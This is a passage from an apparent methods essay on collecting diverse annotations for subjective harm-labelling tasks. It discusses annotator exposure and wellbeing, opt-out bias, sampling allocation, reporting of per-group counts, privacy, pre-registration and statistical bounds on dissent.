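Diversity-aware annotation may also make the work more distressing, because it sends each type of content mainly to the group that flagged it most in the pilot. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined how content moderation projects collect labels. They were concerned that queer annotators face concentrated exposure to homophobic and transphobic material as routine work, on top of the stigma they already experience. They also described raters unfamiliar with queer culture labelling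 drag performances and discussions of queer health as harmful. These concerns come from a small group and don't measure harm, but they show why a project can't solve the problem by excluding queer raters from such content.

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limiting daily exposure, letting annotators opt out, offering mental health resources and spreading difficult tasks across a team. Capping each person's work also limits how precisely a study can measure a small group's views. If each of the ten people in group B gives at most five ratings, the standard error of the group's flag rate can't fall below about 7 percentage points. Recruiting more members, where possible, lets the study collect more ratings without exceeding anyone's cap.

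Opting out can bias the results. Half of group B would flag a typical prompt. If half of those people decline to rate it because they find it too upsetting, and everyone else answers, the observed flag rate falls from 50 to 33 per cent. Weighting by the recorded selection probabilities cannot correct this. The project should count refusals and allow for them when it reports its uncertainty, since pressing people to continue is not acceptable.

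*Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study in which annotators discussed their experiences while judging possibly hateful posts, argues that researchers should count emotional labour as a burden on workers. The study limited the length of each conversation, ended it with a wind-down, and did not press people who gave brief answers on sensitive subjects. But adding this burden to the cost term in the allocation formula would reduce the number of ratings collected from the minority. If the developer counted each rating from group B as four times as costly, the best plan for measuring the gap would take 91 of 200 ratings from B instead of 125. Higher pay and shorter sessions reduce the burden without shrinking the sample. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* also recommends telling annotators about the uneven workload and paying them accordingly.

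### What a study should publish

A reader who sees only the final estimates cannot tell whether a group agrees or the allocation rule stopped sampling it. Researchers should therefore publish the recorded selection probabilities and list any cells whose probability was zero. They should also identify which ratings came from the pilot, the adaptive rounds and the uniform reserve, and mark every answer that a model filled in.

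Morikawa and colleagues recommend reporting how many ratings each group received. A study of value disagreement should report this count for every cell, including empty ones, and the number of people who declined. It should also keep the ratings it excludes through quality checks and explain why it excluded them. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their tests and found only two that were available, had several raters per question and still included known spammers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of papers from 2018 to 2025, records whether each paper describes quality filtering and how it resolved disagreements.

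Publishing full counts can threaten privacy, because a cell with one or two people may identify them. A study can merge the smallest cells in its public tables and let independent reviewers see the full counts.

The researchers should also name their groups and the measures they will report for each before collecting ratings, as Morikawa and colleagues advise. If they test 30 intersections at the usual 5 per cent threshold and the tests are independent, they have a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent difference even if no real differences exist. A developer who chooses the groups after collecting the ratings can also pick a division that shows no disagreement.

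The number of ratings from each group matters most when a study reports no dissent. If two people from a group rated a prompt and neither flagged it, up to 78 per cent of the group could still find it harmful, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit falls to 26 per cent with ten ratings and 10 per cent with 29.
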